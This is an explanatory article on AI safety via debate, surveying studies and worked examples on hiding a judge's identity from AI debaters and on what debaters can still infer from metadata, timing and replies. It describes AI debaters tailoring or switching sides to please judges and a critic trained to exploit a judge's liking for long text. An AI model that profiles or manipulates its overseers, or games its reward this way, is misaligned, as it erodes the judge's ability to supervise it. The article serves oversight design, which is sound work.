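# Hiding the Judge's Identity from AI Debaters, and What They Can Still Infer

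## How AI debate works and what it means to blind the debaters

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people struggle to check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. They hoped that evenly matched debaters would expose each other's errors, so that a judge could decide correctly on questions well beyond the judge's own expertise.

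A debater can win by making the better case on the question, or by working out who the judge is and tailoring its case to them. For example, a devout judge and a secular one may respond to quite different arguments about assisted dying. Blinding means keeping information about who the judge is from the debaters. Removing the judge's name is easy, but the judge's writing, choice of topics, expressions of doubt and verdicts can still give clues, because they depend in part on who the judge is. No published experiment appears to have blinded AI debaters to their judge and then measured how much they could still infer, so most of the evidence on blinding comes from studies of related problems.

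### The game and the reward

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of dispute to a point that a person can check, rather than weigh every fact about both places. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues treated as an open empirical question.

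The verdict also serves as a training signal. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model both solve a mathematics problem and criticise the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training then adjusted the model towards whatever had earned more. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the judge's stated confidence as the reward instead of a count of votes. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They also pointed out that the finished system can answer questions without debating. The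 judge's tastes during training therefore also shape the answers that users get later.

Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge find a known right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were 84% accurate, compared with 74% in what the field calls consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser who argued one side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They reported 76% accuracy for AI judges and 88% for human ones, up from 48% and 60% without any help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but where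 the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

The results from 2026 are better for debate, though uneven. Training runs by Kenton and colleagues (2026) gave the first evidence that debate makes a model slower to exploit its judge's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges gave mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found gains in three of five pairings of debater and judge, as they report in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

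### Questions without an answer key

Each of those accuracy figures compares a verdict with a known answer, which questions of value don't have. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and noted that neither the debaters nor the judge had a ground truth, which makes judge accuracy impossible to compute. Developers would also like debate to work on such questions. The 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues lists "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, because nobody has labels for them.

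Irving and colleagues wrote that someone might accept debate for telling cats from dogs but still distrust it for complex moral questions. They asked whether argument can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches what one already thinks.

If a debater flatters the judge's outlook on a factual question, its opponent can still respond with a quotation or a counterexample. Value questions offer less evidence of this kind. Two judges can read the same exchange about assisted dying and reach opposite verdicts without either misreading a fact, and the judge's outlook may then predict the verdict better than anything in the transcript. Outlook can also matter in factual disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) deliberately recruited judges with mainstream and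 with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to see whether debate could guide both towards accurate answers.

A verdict on a value question ought to depend on the values of the person giving it, so the judge's outlook is not a defect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values "with differences between groups of people taken into account". The problem is tailoring, where a debater changes its argument because of what it believes about the judge. The verdict then depends less on which position survives criticism and more on which argument suited the judge. In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that language models did lean towards the judge's views when the judge was described to them.

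However, many persuasive tactics work without any knowledge of the judge, so blinding the debaters does not prevent them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people detective mysteries argued by two AI debaters. In some versions, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to have a lasting effect. Pooled across these tactics, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The team used only dialogues that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so this figure applies to tactics selected for their effect. Everyone who read a given dialogue saw the same text, with no tactics tailored to the individual.

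### What reaches the debaters

Debaters can learn about the judge before the first argument. If the judge wrote the question or chose its topic, the question itself can reveal something about them. This doesn't happen in most experiments, because researchers take the questions from a fixed dataset. The question may also come with profile data, such as the judge's name, account history, location, occupation, or an outright description of their outlook. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior beliefs and withheld them from the debaters. This is a form of blinding, although the study was designed to measure changes of mind, not leakage.

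Debaters can learn more about the judge during the debate. In the interactive version that Khan and colleagues tested, the judge could comment after each round to ask for a clarification or point to a sub-problem, and both debaters could see the comment for the rest of the debate. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues also stated a probability for each answer as the debate went on. Each debater's score depended on the judge's final probability for its side, so a debater could track its likely score and adjust its arguments. Those judges also chose when to stop, so debaters could infer from a request for another round that the judge was still undecided, and from an early end which arguments had been enough.

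The verdict comes too late to help a debater in the same debate, but a debater with access to past debates could use them in later rounds, a possibility that Irving and colleagues mentioned in 2018. Verdicts also shape a debater without that access, through training. When Kenton and colleagues first trained their 2026 critic without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer. Training on verdicts was enough to teach it to exploit the judge's weakness for long text, and it soon won on almost every problem. The judge was a single unchanging AI and the problems were mathematical, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that training on verdicts from a pool of human judges with shared moral leanings would similarly fit a debater to those leanings.

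### Name, group and view

Blinding can mean hiding any of three facts about a judge: their name, their group (such as a party, religion, profession or region), or their view, meaning the outlook that will affect how they decide the question. A debater needs to know only the view to tailor its arguments, and a system that completely hides the name can still reveal the view.

Suppose that in a pool of 100 judges, 60 hold view A on a question and 40 hold view B. A debater that knows only these totals should guess A for every judge, and it will be right for 60 of them. This 60% is the base rate against which to measure any leak.

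Now suppose that 50 of the judges live in cities and 50 in the countryside, and that 45 of the city judges hold view A but only 15 of the rural ones do. The operator removes every name but forgets to remove the location. The debater still has only a 1 in 50 chance of naming its judge, but it can now guess the judge's view much more accurately. If it guesses A for city judges and B for rural ones, it is right 45 + 35 = 80 times in 100. For the other 20 judges the guess is wrong, so an argument tailored to their group would be aimed at a view they don't hold.

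A debater that learns the judge's full name but knows nothing else about that person is still at 60%. The name is a risk when the debater can connect it to other information, such as a public profile or a record of earlier verdicts.

### Measuring what a cue gives away

Bayes' rule describes how a guess should change when a new cue arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. In the example the odds of A against B start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how many times more probable the cue is from a judge of view A than from a judge of view B, and the rule is a single multiplication:

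odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Of the 60 judges with view A, 45 (75%) live in cities, compared with 5 (12.5%) of the 40 with view B. A judge with view A is six times as likely to live in a city. Learning that a judge lives in a city therefore raises the odds that they hold view A from 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of 90%. This matches the direct count, since 45 of the 50 city judges hold view A.

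Several weak cues together can change a debater's guess even if one alone would not. Suppose a judge with view B is 1.2 times as likely to use a certain phrase as a judge with view A. Seeing it once lowers the odds of A from 1.5 to 1.25, so the debater's best guess is still A. Three such cues divide the odds by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73, which lowers them to 0.87 and changes the best guess to B. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent among judges with the same view, so three phrases from one regional dialect are closer to one cue than to three.

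To compare a leak of the name with a leak of the view, it helps to have a common unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the field of candidates. Singling out one judge among 100 takes log2(100) = 6.64 bits, a little under seven halvings. Learning the view takes far less:

0.6 × log2(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log2(1/0.4) = 0.97 bits

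The 0.97 bits is an average over the pool. Learning that a judge holds the more common view, A, gives 0.74 bits, while learning that a judge holds the rarer view, B, gives 1.32. No cue or set of cues can give more than 0.97 bits about a judge's view on average. If the pool were evenly split, the limit would be exactly 1 bit. The city-or-country cue gives about 0.30 bits.

A debater that has fully learned the judge's view still has 60 or 40 candidates for the judge's name, so it is, on average, 5.67 bits short of identifying the judge. An operator could therefore withhold about 85% of the information that identifies a judge without protecting anything the debater needs to tailor its arguments. The 60/40 split applies to only one question. The same 100 people might split 90 to 10 on another, in which case the debater would start with a much better guess and have less left to learn.

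How much the information helps a debater depends on how differently the two kinds of judge respond to arguments. Suppose an argument from liberty persuades 70% of A judges and 40% of B judges, while an argument from fairness persuades 40% of A judges and 70% of B judges. A debater that knows only the base rate uses the liberty argument on everyone and wins 58% of the time. It wins 64% of the time if it knows the judge's location, and 70% if it knows the judge's view. Training on verdicts would push a debater towards those extra wins even if nobody asked it to profile the judge.

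In self-play, where both debaters are copies of one model, each side can make the same guess about the judge, so any advantage from guessing may cancel out. This does not help the judge much, because both sides have then chosen arguments to fit the judge's outlook and may never raise considerations that challenge it.

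## What debaters do when they are told who the judge is

Hiding the judge's identity is useful only if debaters act on what they know about the judge, and if doing so wins them debates they would otherwise lose. Researchers can test this by running the same task twice, once with information about the judge and once without. These comparisons give fairly strong evidence that language models change their behavior when told about the judge. There is much less evidence that the changes win debates, and trials of AI persuasion on people have had conflicting results on how much personal information about the listener helps.

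### Choosing the judge's side

A debater that can pick its own side can use knowledge of the judge crudely, by taking the position the judge already holds. Carro and colleagues tested for this in their 2025 experiments. To find which side each model would take without information about the judge, they put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash). They asked each question five times and treated the most frequent answer as the model's prior stance. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. They did this because a model whose answer changes with the wording might switch sides for reasons unrelated to the judge.

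For each remaining question, the team wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one case the model had put duty ahead of retribution, so the team described a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. The team then told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which side it would defend in front of that judge. In the comparison condition, the model got the same question and goal but no description.

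All four models abandoned their prior stance much more often when they had the description. The team checked the difference with McNemar's test, which is suited to comparing the same model's answers to the same questions under two conditions. The test excludes questions where the description made no difference, then compares how often the model switched sides only with the description and how often it switched only without it. If descriptions had no effect, these counts should be about equal. The p-value was below 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries. The p-value doesn't measure how large the shift was.

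The models also switched in consultancy, where nobody argued against them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often there than in debate, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

The experiment measured which side the debaters chose, but its win rates can't show whether siding with the judge helps them win. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and never played the person described to the debaters. A debater might therefore write for a vindictive judge but have its arguments read by an impartial one. Carro and colleagues list the effect of stance choice on win rates among their open questions.

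Switching sides probably has a cost. Each model won more often when it defended its prior stance than when it argued against it, so a debater that changes sides to please the judge may argue less persuasively. (When GPT-5 compared single arguments instead of whole debates, it rated those written against the model's own stance as clearer and more relevant, so the cost may not lie in the quality of the writing.)

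Debaters could also gain a lot by arguing for the side the judge already favors. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with the models taking turns on both sides, and on average 84.5% of those verdicts went to the same side. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. They also note that some positions are easier to defend than others, so the figure does not isolate the effect of those beliefs. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, provides more direct evidence, using a dataset of 27,756 persuasive arguments with controlled variation in the side each one took. AI judges scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-crafted argument against it, even when they were told to judge only the rhetoric. With such a judge, a debater's choice of side could matter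 more than the quality of its arguments.

Operators can prevent debaters from choosing their side by assigning it, without hiding the judge's identity. Many debate experiments already do this, although Kenton and colleagues tested a version in 2024 in which one debater chooses. Once the sides are fixed, a debater can only tailor its arguments to the judge. The 2025 experiments don't measure how much that helps, because the team ran full debates only with the judge's description in the prompt and had none without it for comparison.

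### Writing for a named judge

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, measured whether a model that knows who the judge is writes answers the judge prefers, though in a simpler setting than debate. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from different AI models. A model answered each question twice, once with a prompt that named the AI model judging the answer and once with a prompt that called the judge "Anonymous". The judge then read both answers and picked one or declared a tie.

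For each pairing of writer and judge, the team calculated a win-lose ratio. The formula in their appendix is:

win-lose ratio = wins for the informed answer ÷ (number of questions − wins for the informed answer)

A ratio of 1 means the informed answer won exactly half of the comparisons. Most pairings had a ratio above 1, so knowing the judge's name usually helped. The formula counts ties against the informed answer, so the ratio, if anything, understates the advantage.

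Ties also matter for the most striking exception, which is DeepSeek judging its own answers. The ratio there was 0.63, so the informed answer won about 39% of the time. Knowing the judge may not have done harm, because the other 61% includes ties. If 35% were losses and 26% were ties, for example, the informed answers would still have won more often than they lost. Other models also found DeepSeek the hardest judge to adapt to, while most models adapted strongly to Llama.

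The ratio for any one pairing is also noisy. With 100 questions and no ties, chance alone would put it between 0.67 and 1.5 about 95% of the time, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single ratio.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a question about the ideal growing conditions for wild sugarcane. When it was told that OpenAI's o4-mini would be the judge, it specified eight hours of direct sunlight a day and mentioned how far apart the plants should grow. Its answer for the anonymous judge left these details out and ended by offering more information. The judge preferred the fuller answer and cited the extra detail. Choi and colleagues observed that o4-mini generally favoured detailed answers, despite instructions not to let length affect the verdict.

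The experiment has no control that separates tailoring from effort. A model might write more carefully for any named evaluator, even one it knows nothing about. Giving each model the wrong judge's name would help distinguish the two, but each model wrote only one answer with the correct name and one with no name.

If the models were tailoring their answers, the judge's name was useful because they had already learned something about that judge's tastes. Those tastes concerned detail and presentation, and the study did not test whether a model can exploit a judge's moral or political outlook in the same way. The models also faced no opponent who could point out weaknesses in a tailored answer. Choi and colleagues recommend anonymising models during evaluations, but models can sometimes recognise a judge model from its text alone.

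### When both debaters know the judge's beliefs

An experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to testing blinding inside a debate. The researchers built AI judges from the profiles of their human judges, both mainstream and sceptical. Each profile gave the person's age, gender, education, type of location and politics, along with their beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. GPT-4o judged debates in the role of that person. Both debaters saw the profile in one condition, and neither saw it in the other.

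Judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' profiles and 77.3% of the time when they did not. The researchers took this as support for personalising debates to the judge, the opposite of blinding. A difference of 1.2 percentage points is weak support for that advice, but it gives some reason to doubt that disclosure always makes verdicts worse.

Disclosure might do little harm here for several reasons. Both debaters had the profile, so it gave neither an advantage. The claims were factual, and the debaters could cite reference sources to counter a misleading appeal to the judge's beliefs. An honest debater can also use the profile to address the particular misconception that keeps this judge from the right answer. Choi and colleagues found a similar benefit when one model explained mathematics problems to another. The accuracy of weaker models rose by up to 10%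 when the explainer was told which model it was helping.

Judge accuracy can miss a good deal of tailoring. Suppose disclosure shifts ten verdicts towards what the judge already believed, correcting six errors and introducing four. Accuracy rises slightly, even though the debaters have steered all ten verdicts by appealing to the judge's beliefs. To detect this, a researcher would need to record how often verdicts matched the judge's prior view, with and without disclosure. That would also be one of the few measures available for value questions, where accuracy has no meaning.

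In their 2026 study of prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues balanced the judges so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. They used several techniques to simulate these beliefs in the AI judges. The debaters weren't told the judges' beliefs and couldn't infer them during the debate, because the judges read only finished debates. The human judges therefore became more accurate without any tailoring to the individual judge, which is evidence that a blinded debate can still correct mistaken beliefs. But the study had no condition in which debaters knew the judge's beliefs, so it can't show whether disclosure would have made the gain larger or smaller.

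### Personalised persuasion in trials with people

Experiments on AI persuasion offer more data on human audiences, though the participants don't judge a debate. They typically state how much they agree with a claim before and after reading a message or talking to an AI model. Researchers can vary whether the AI has personal information about the participant.

Papers differ on how much this information helps. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, whereas *Tailored Truths* (2025) calls the results for demographic data mixed.

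The best-known evidence for a large effect is a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which people and language models debated each other. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, personalisation increased the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If the odds start out even, this raises the chance of persuasion only from 50% to 64%. *Tailored Truths* describes the result as models being about 80% more persuasive, which a reader could easily mistake for a jump from 50% to 90%.

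Later papers also differ on the baseline for the 81.2% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* gives it as a persuader without personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information. If the baseline was human, the figure combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 already had over people. Blinding would remove only the benefit of the information.

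An AI model can have a considerable advantage over human writers even without personal data about its readers. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that AI-written donation appeals outperformed human-written ones across levels of personalisation. The experiment compared generic appeals with appeals matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and with deliberately mismatched ones. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. A mismatched appeal is equivalent to a debater's wrong guess about its judge, so this design can show how much persuasiveness a debater might lose by guessing wrong, as well as how much it might gain by guessing right.

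The most important comparison for blinding is between the same AI with and without personal data about the person it is trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) made this comparison in large survey experiments that randomly assigned whether the model received the participant's data. Participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

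Studies that isolate the data in this way have often found small gains. *Tailored Truths* reports that in an earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4's political messages were equally persuasive with and without microtargeting, the practice of fitting a message to a narrow group. *Sensed but Not Told* also cites large studies in which microtargeting added little compared with strong generic prompts. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reviews research in which GPT-4 matched political campaign professionals overall, but fitting its messages to a persona brought limited average gains.

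Other studies found larger effects from tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* also covers four studies in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than unpersonalised ones. *Tailored Truths* cites Tappin and colleagues, who found that microtargeting on a few demographic traits was 70% more effective than sending everyone the best message.

### Why the trials disagree, and what it means for blinding

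The trials may disagree partly because their generic messages varied in quality. Knowing who is listening helps a debater little when one argument persuades nearly everyone, but much more when each argument appeals to some people and puts others off. Factual disputes often have a strong general argument, namely the evidence. Value questions may have fewer such arguments because people start from different principles, so blinding probably matters more for them. None of these trials tested this explanation directly.

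The kind of information also matters, because age, gender or location is only a clue to what a person thinks about a particular question. In the earlier example of 100 judges, knowing the judge's location gave a debater only half as many extra wins as knowing the judge's view. A trial that supplies only demographic data could therefore find a small effect even if knowing the judge's view would help far more. This makes the null results less reassuring for an operator whose debaters might see a judge's stated opinions or past verdicts.

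A small average effect can also hide large effects on particular people. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a study of deceptive AI arguments in which the effect depended on participants' knowledge of the topic, their involvement in it, and how the argument related to their prior stance. A debater that tailors its argument may also change how a judge feels without changing how they vote. The same paper describes experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied the AI's emotional language and personality. Trust and empathy changed, but donation decisions did not consistently change with them.

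Even a small average gain could matter once training begins. Suppose that tailoring raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. A trial with 450 people in each group has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so it would probably fail to detect the effect. Over 100,000 training debates, that gain would add 2,000 wins, far more than luck would produce, and training would reinforce the habits that led to each win. Large trials can detect smaller effects, but they mostly test models that nobody has trained to persuade a particular group of judges. A debater trained on those judges' verdicts might learn to use the same information much better. If so, the trials would understate the advantage that blinding has to prevent.

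## Withholding judge metadata and standardizing the interface

The simplest way to hide the judge's identity from an AI debater is to leave the judge's details out of everything the debater receives. The debater can use only what it learned in training, what the operator's software puts in its prompt, and what it can fetch with tools such as web search. Much of what the software could pass on is metadata, here meaning data about the judge or the session rather than what the judge writes about the question.

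A debate needs very little of this. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues gave each debater a name for itself and its opponent, the two opposing statements, the side to argue, a word limit and the number of rounds. They told each debater to persuade the judge, who would decide the winner, but gave no details about the judge. Building a prompt like this from selected fields is safer than copying the full session record and deleting the sensitive parts, because if a later software update adds a field to the record, it stays out of the prompt unless someone adds it.

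Withholding metadata removes information about the particular judge, but a debater may still tailor its arguments to a typical one. In the 2025 experiments, debaters without a description of the judge very occasionally argued against their own prior stance, and Carro and colleagues left the reason open. The debaters may have been guessing at what most judges would accept, or the choice may have been random.

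### Name, profile, location and language

A judge's name can suggest their gender, religion or nationality, even to a debater that knows nothing else about them. If the judge is well known, the debater may have learned about them in training. This also applies to AI judges, since the models that tailored their answers to a named judge model did so without looking anything up. Debates don't require the name, so the software can call every judge "the judge".

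A profile reveals the judge more directly, particularly if it includes a party, a religion or a few sentences of self-description. Removing only the obviously sensitive fields may not be enough. Suppose the profiles of 100 judges keep an age band with five values, a region with four and an occupation group with five, which gives 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations. If the judges were spread over these at random, about 37 would each be the only one with their combination, and a debater with a staff list could identify them. It is safest to send no profile.

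A debater can learn a judge's location from a dedicated field, or infer it from a network address, a time zone, a currency or the order of day and month in a date. The operator can route messages through a server that discards the address, and convert dates and units to a single format. A language setting also narrows down where a judge comes from. This cue disappears if every judge works in one language or the software translates their messages into one, though a translation may keep some of the writer's style.

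Web access lets a debater learn more from almost all of these fields. With only a name and a search engine, it can find the judge's employer, published articles and old posts about the question under debate. Even without the name, an occupation and a town can be enough to identify the judge, and so can a distinctive question that the judge has also posted on a public forum. An operator can cut off web access during the debate and give both debaters the same fixed library of documents to quote from. The operator still has to withhold the name, because cutting off the web doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

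### Time stamps and reply delay

Time stamps on a judge's replies can reveal their time zone and, over several weeks, whether they work nights or have a day job. A judge who never replies between Friday evening and Saturday evening may be an observant Jew, which could matter a great deal in a debate about assisted dying. Debaters only need to know the order of the messages, so the software can number the rounds and leave out the times.

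The reply delay is the time a judge takes to respond. A long pause after an argument may mean that the judge found it difficult, and a judge who always answers within two seconds is probably an AI model. An AI debater doesn't notice the wait between its turns, so it learns of the delay only if the transcript includes timestamps or the debater has a tool that reads a clock. This makes the delay easier to hide from an AI debater than from a human one.

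Michael and colleagues dealt with the same kind of leak, but from debaters to judge, in their 2023 experiment at New York University. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so a judge who saw each speech as it arrived could have guessed who was lying. The platform therefore showed the judge the speeches only after both debaters had submitted them.

### Session identifiers and stored memory

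Software often keeps track of judges with labels such as "Judge 17". A label that stays the same across debates is a persistent pseudonym. A debater learns nothing about the judge from it at first, but it links everything Judge 17 does afterwards.

In the earlier pool, 60 judges hold view A and 40 hold view B. Suppose each debate produces one weak cue that is twice as likely to come from a B judge. After one debate, the odds of A fall from 1.5 to 0.75, so the debater gives B a 57% chance. If the debater sees the same kind of cue in four debates and knows from the label that they all had the same judge, the odds fall to 1.5 ÷ 16, or about 0.09, and the chance of B rises to 91%, again assuming the cues are independent. Without the label, the debater would start again from 60/40 each time. The label also lets the debater combine a judge's past verdicts in the same way.

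Each judge should get a new random identifier for every debate, and the list linking identifiers to people should be kept where debaters can't reach it. The identifier shouldn't be computed from the judge's name, even with a hash function, which turns the name into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. With a pool of only 100 judges, a debater that can run code, knows which function the system uses and has a list of the judges can hash every name and look for the match, without reversing anything.

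Stored memory may reveal more than any other field. Some AI systems keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next. If the judge is also a regular user of the system, those notes could include the judge's religion, family circumstances and stated opinions, and a debater with access to them would have little left to infer. The operator can start each debater with an empty memory, outside any user's account, and delete its notes when the debate ends.

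Example transcripts in a prompt can also give a debater a small memory of past debates. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as a debater, they included two earlier human debates in its prompt, along with the judges' comments, and told it to notice how directly the debaters engaged with those comments. The comments came from people in the same small group that would judge GPT-4. Two debates are probably too few to profile a judge, but a prompt containing hundreds might be enough.

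### A fixed form for the judge

Even when all metadata is withheld, the judge's messages during the debate still depend on who writes them. A standardized interface limits this by replacing free text with the same form for every judge.

In one possible design, the debaters number their points, and after each round the judge chooses a request from a short menu: clarify a point, give evidence for it, answer the opponent's objection to it, or make no request. The judge enters only the point's number, and the software writes the sentence. Both debaters then read the same wording, such as "Please give evidence for point 3", whoever the judge is. This hides the judge's own wording, but the debaters can still see which point the judge cared about.

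If the judge reports a level of confidence, the form can offer bands, such as "strongly A", "leaning A", "undecided", "leaning B" and "strongly B", instead of a number from 0 to 100, because exact numbers can reveal personal habits. In the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published, most of the judges' reports are round figures such as 50% or 70%, but a few are 54%, 67% or 91%. A judge who regularly used unrounded figures would be easy to recognise.

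The software then holds each reply until a fixed time. It can also collect the replies from many debates and release them together, so that the arrival time shows only when the batch closed. Batching slows the debates, since each one has to wait for the slowest judge in the batch. Judges will sometimes miss the deadline, so the form needs a default such as "no request" to avoid revealing which judges are slow.

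Menu sentences are all about the same length, so a talkative judge looks like a terse one. The number of rounds should also be fixed, because letting judges stop early would reveal how patient they are. In the New York University experiment, where judges decided when to stop, human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

A fixed number of rounds might also improve verdicts. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that judges had got wrong and found that in a third of them the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. The team suggested requiring at least one more round in such cases.

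The rest of the form is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. The same team first tried debates in which the judge couldn't comment at all. Debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point and repeated themselves, while judges had basic confusions that nobody addressed. The team then recommended free text and judge interaction for future experiments. A menu would fall between silence and free text, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it keeps enough of the benefit of free text.

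### How much a form can carry

An operator can put an upper limit on what a form gives away by counting the different messages it allows. The capacity of a form, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that count:

capacity = log2(number of possible messages)

| What the judge sends | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1.00 |
| One answer on a five-option form | 5 | 2.32 |
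| One confidence report from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 |
| Three answers on a five-option form | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 6.97 |
| Three confidence reports from 0 to 100 | 101 × 101 × 101 = 1,030,301 | 19.97 |
| One 750-character comment, using only 26 letters and spaces | 27 to the power of 750 | about 3,566 |

Identifying one judge among 100 takes 6.64 bits. A single confidence report can carry just enough information to do this, and so can three answers on a five-option form. If each judge had a fixed, unique pattern of three answers, and a debater knew which pattern belonged to which judge, it could identify the judge after three rounds.

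The count has to include everything the debater can observe. If judges may skip a question, the five options become six, and three rounds allow 216 patterns. If the debater can also see the minute within the hour at which a reply arrived, each reply carries up to another 5.9 bits. That is more than twice the capacity of the five-option answer, so a carefully designed form does little good if the software delivers answers as soon as the judge clicks.

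Capacity is a ceiling, and actual leakage can be far below it. Two things reduce it. Judges don't use all the possible answers equally often, and the answers they do use may have little to do with who they are. In symbols:

information about the judge ≤ variety of the answers in practice ≤ capacity

The New York University data illustrate the first of these reductions. Judges stated a probability before reading any arguments, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. That range contains only 11 of the 101 possible whole-number percentages. Even if judges used those 11 values equally often and spread the remaining 9% of reports evenly over the other 90, the variety would be about 4.2 bits instead of 6.66. The true figure is even lower if most judges entered 50%, as the published transcripts suggest.

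Two questions illustrate the second reduction. Each allows two answers, so each has a capacity of 1 bit. The first is "Was the last argument clear?" If 70% of both A judges and B judges answer yes, the answer reveals nothing about the judge's view. The second is "Which needs more discussion, freedom or fairness?" If 80% of A judges but only 30% of B judges choose freedom, a debater that hears "freedom" should raise its estimate of the chance that the judge is an A judge from 60% to 80%. One that hears "fairness" should give B a 70% chance. By guessing the more likely view after each answer, the debater is correct for 76 judges in 100 instead of 60. The answer leaks about 0.19 bits.

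A low capacity can therefore guarantee that a debater won't identify the judge by name, but it protects the judge's view much less well. The view carries only 0.97 bits in this pool, so a single yes-or-no answer can reveal all of it. An operator who relied on capacity alone to guarantee that the view stays hidden would have to allow almost no communication. Choosing questions that both groups answer alike protects the view better than cutting the number of options from ten to five.

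Confidence reports are a particular problem on value questions. The judges at New York University started near 50% because they hadn't read the science fiction stories they were asked about, but someone asked about assisted dying usually has an opinion already. A confidence report before the first argument comes close to revealing that opinion. Bands don't help, because "leaning A" reveals nearly as much as "72% A". The operator can instead hide the judge's confidence until the debate is over and use it only to calculate the reward.

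### Hidden names in the New York University debates

The experiment by Michael and colleagues is the closest historical case of debates on a platform that hid participants from one another. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In 250 of these, people rather than GPT-4 argued before the judge. The platform hid everyone's identity until they had filled in a feedback form at the end.

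The interface hid little besides the judges' names. On each turn, the judge could write up to 750 characters to the debaters, who also saw the judge's current probability for each answer. The researchers wanted debaters to have this information because it helped them understand what the judge believed.

Participants could see who had taken part in a debate once they had completed the form. Each finished debate therefore gave a debater several comments by a judge whose name they now knew, which could help them recognise that judge later. Debaters could also rule out a judge they had already faced on the same story, because the team let each person judge only one question per story to stop information passing between debates. This would usually have ruled out only one or two people, since there were fewer than three human debates per story on average.

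On the feedback form, participants answered the question "Do you know or can you guess who else was in this debate?" by choosing a name for each of the other roles. With two debaters in each of the 154 human debates and one consultant in each of the 96 human consultancies, the team could have collected up to 404 guesses about a judge. Someone guessing at random among the 18 other participants would be right 1 time in 18, or about 22 times in 404. A number well above that would have shown that hiding names was not enough to conceal the judge's identity.

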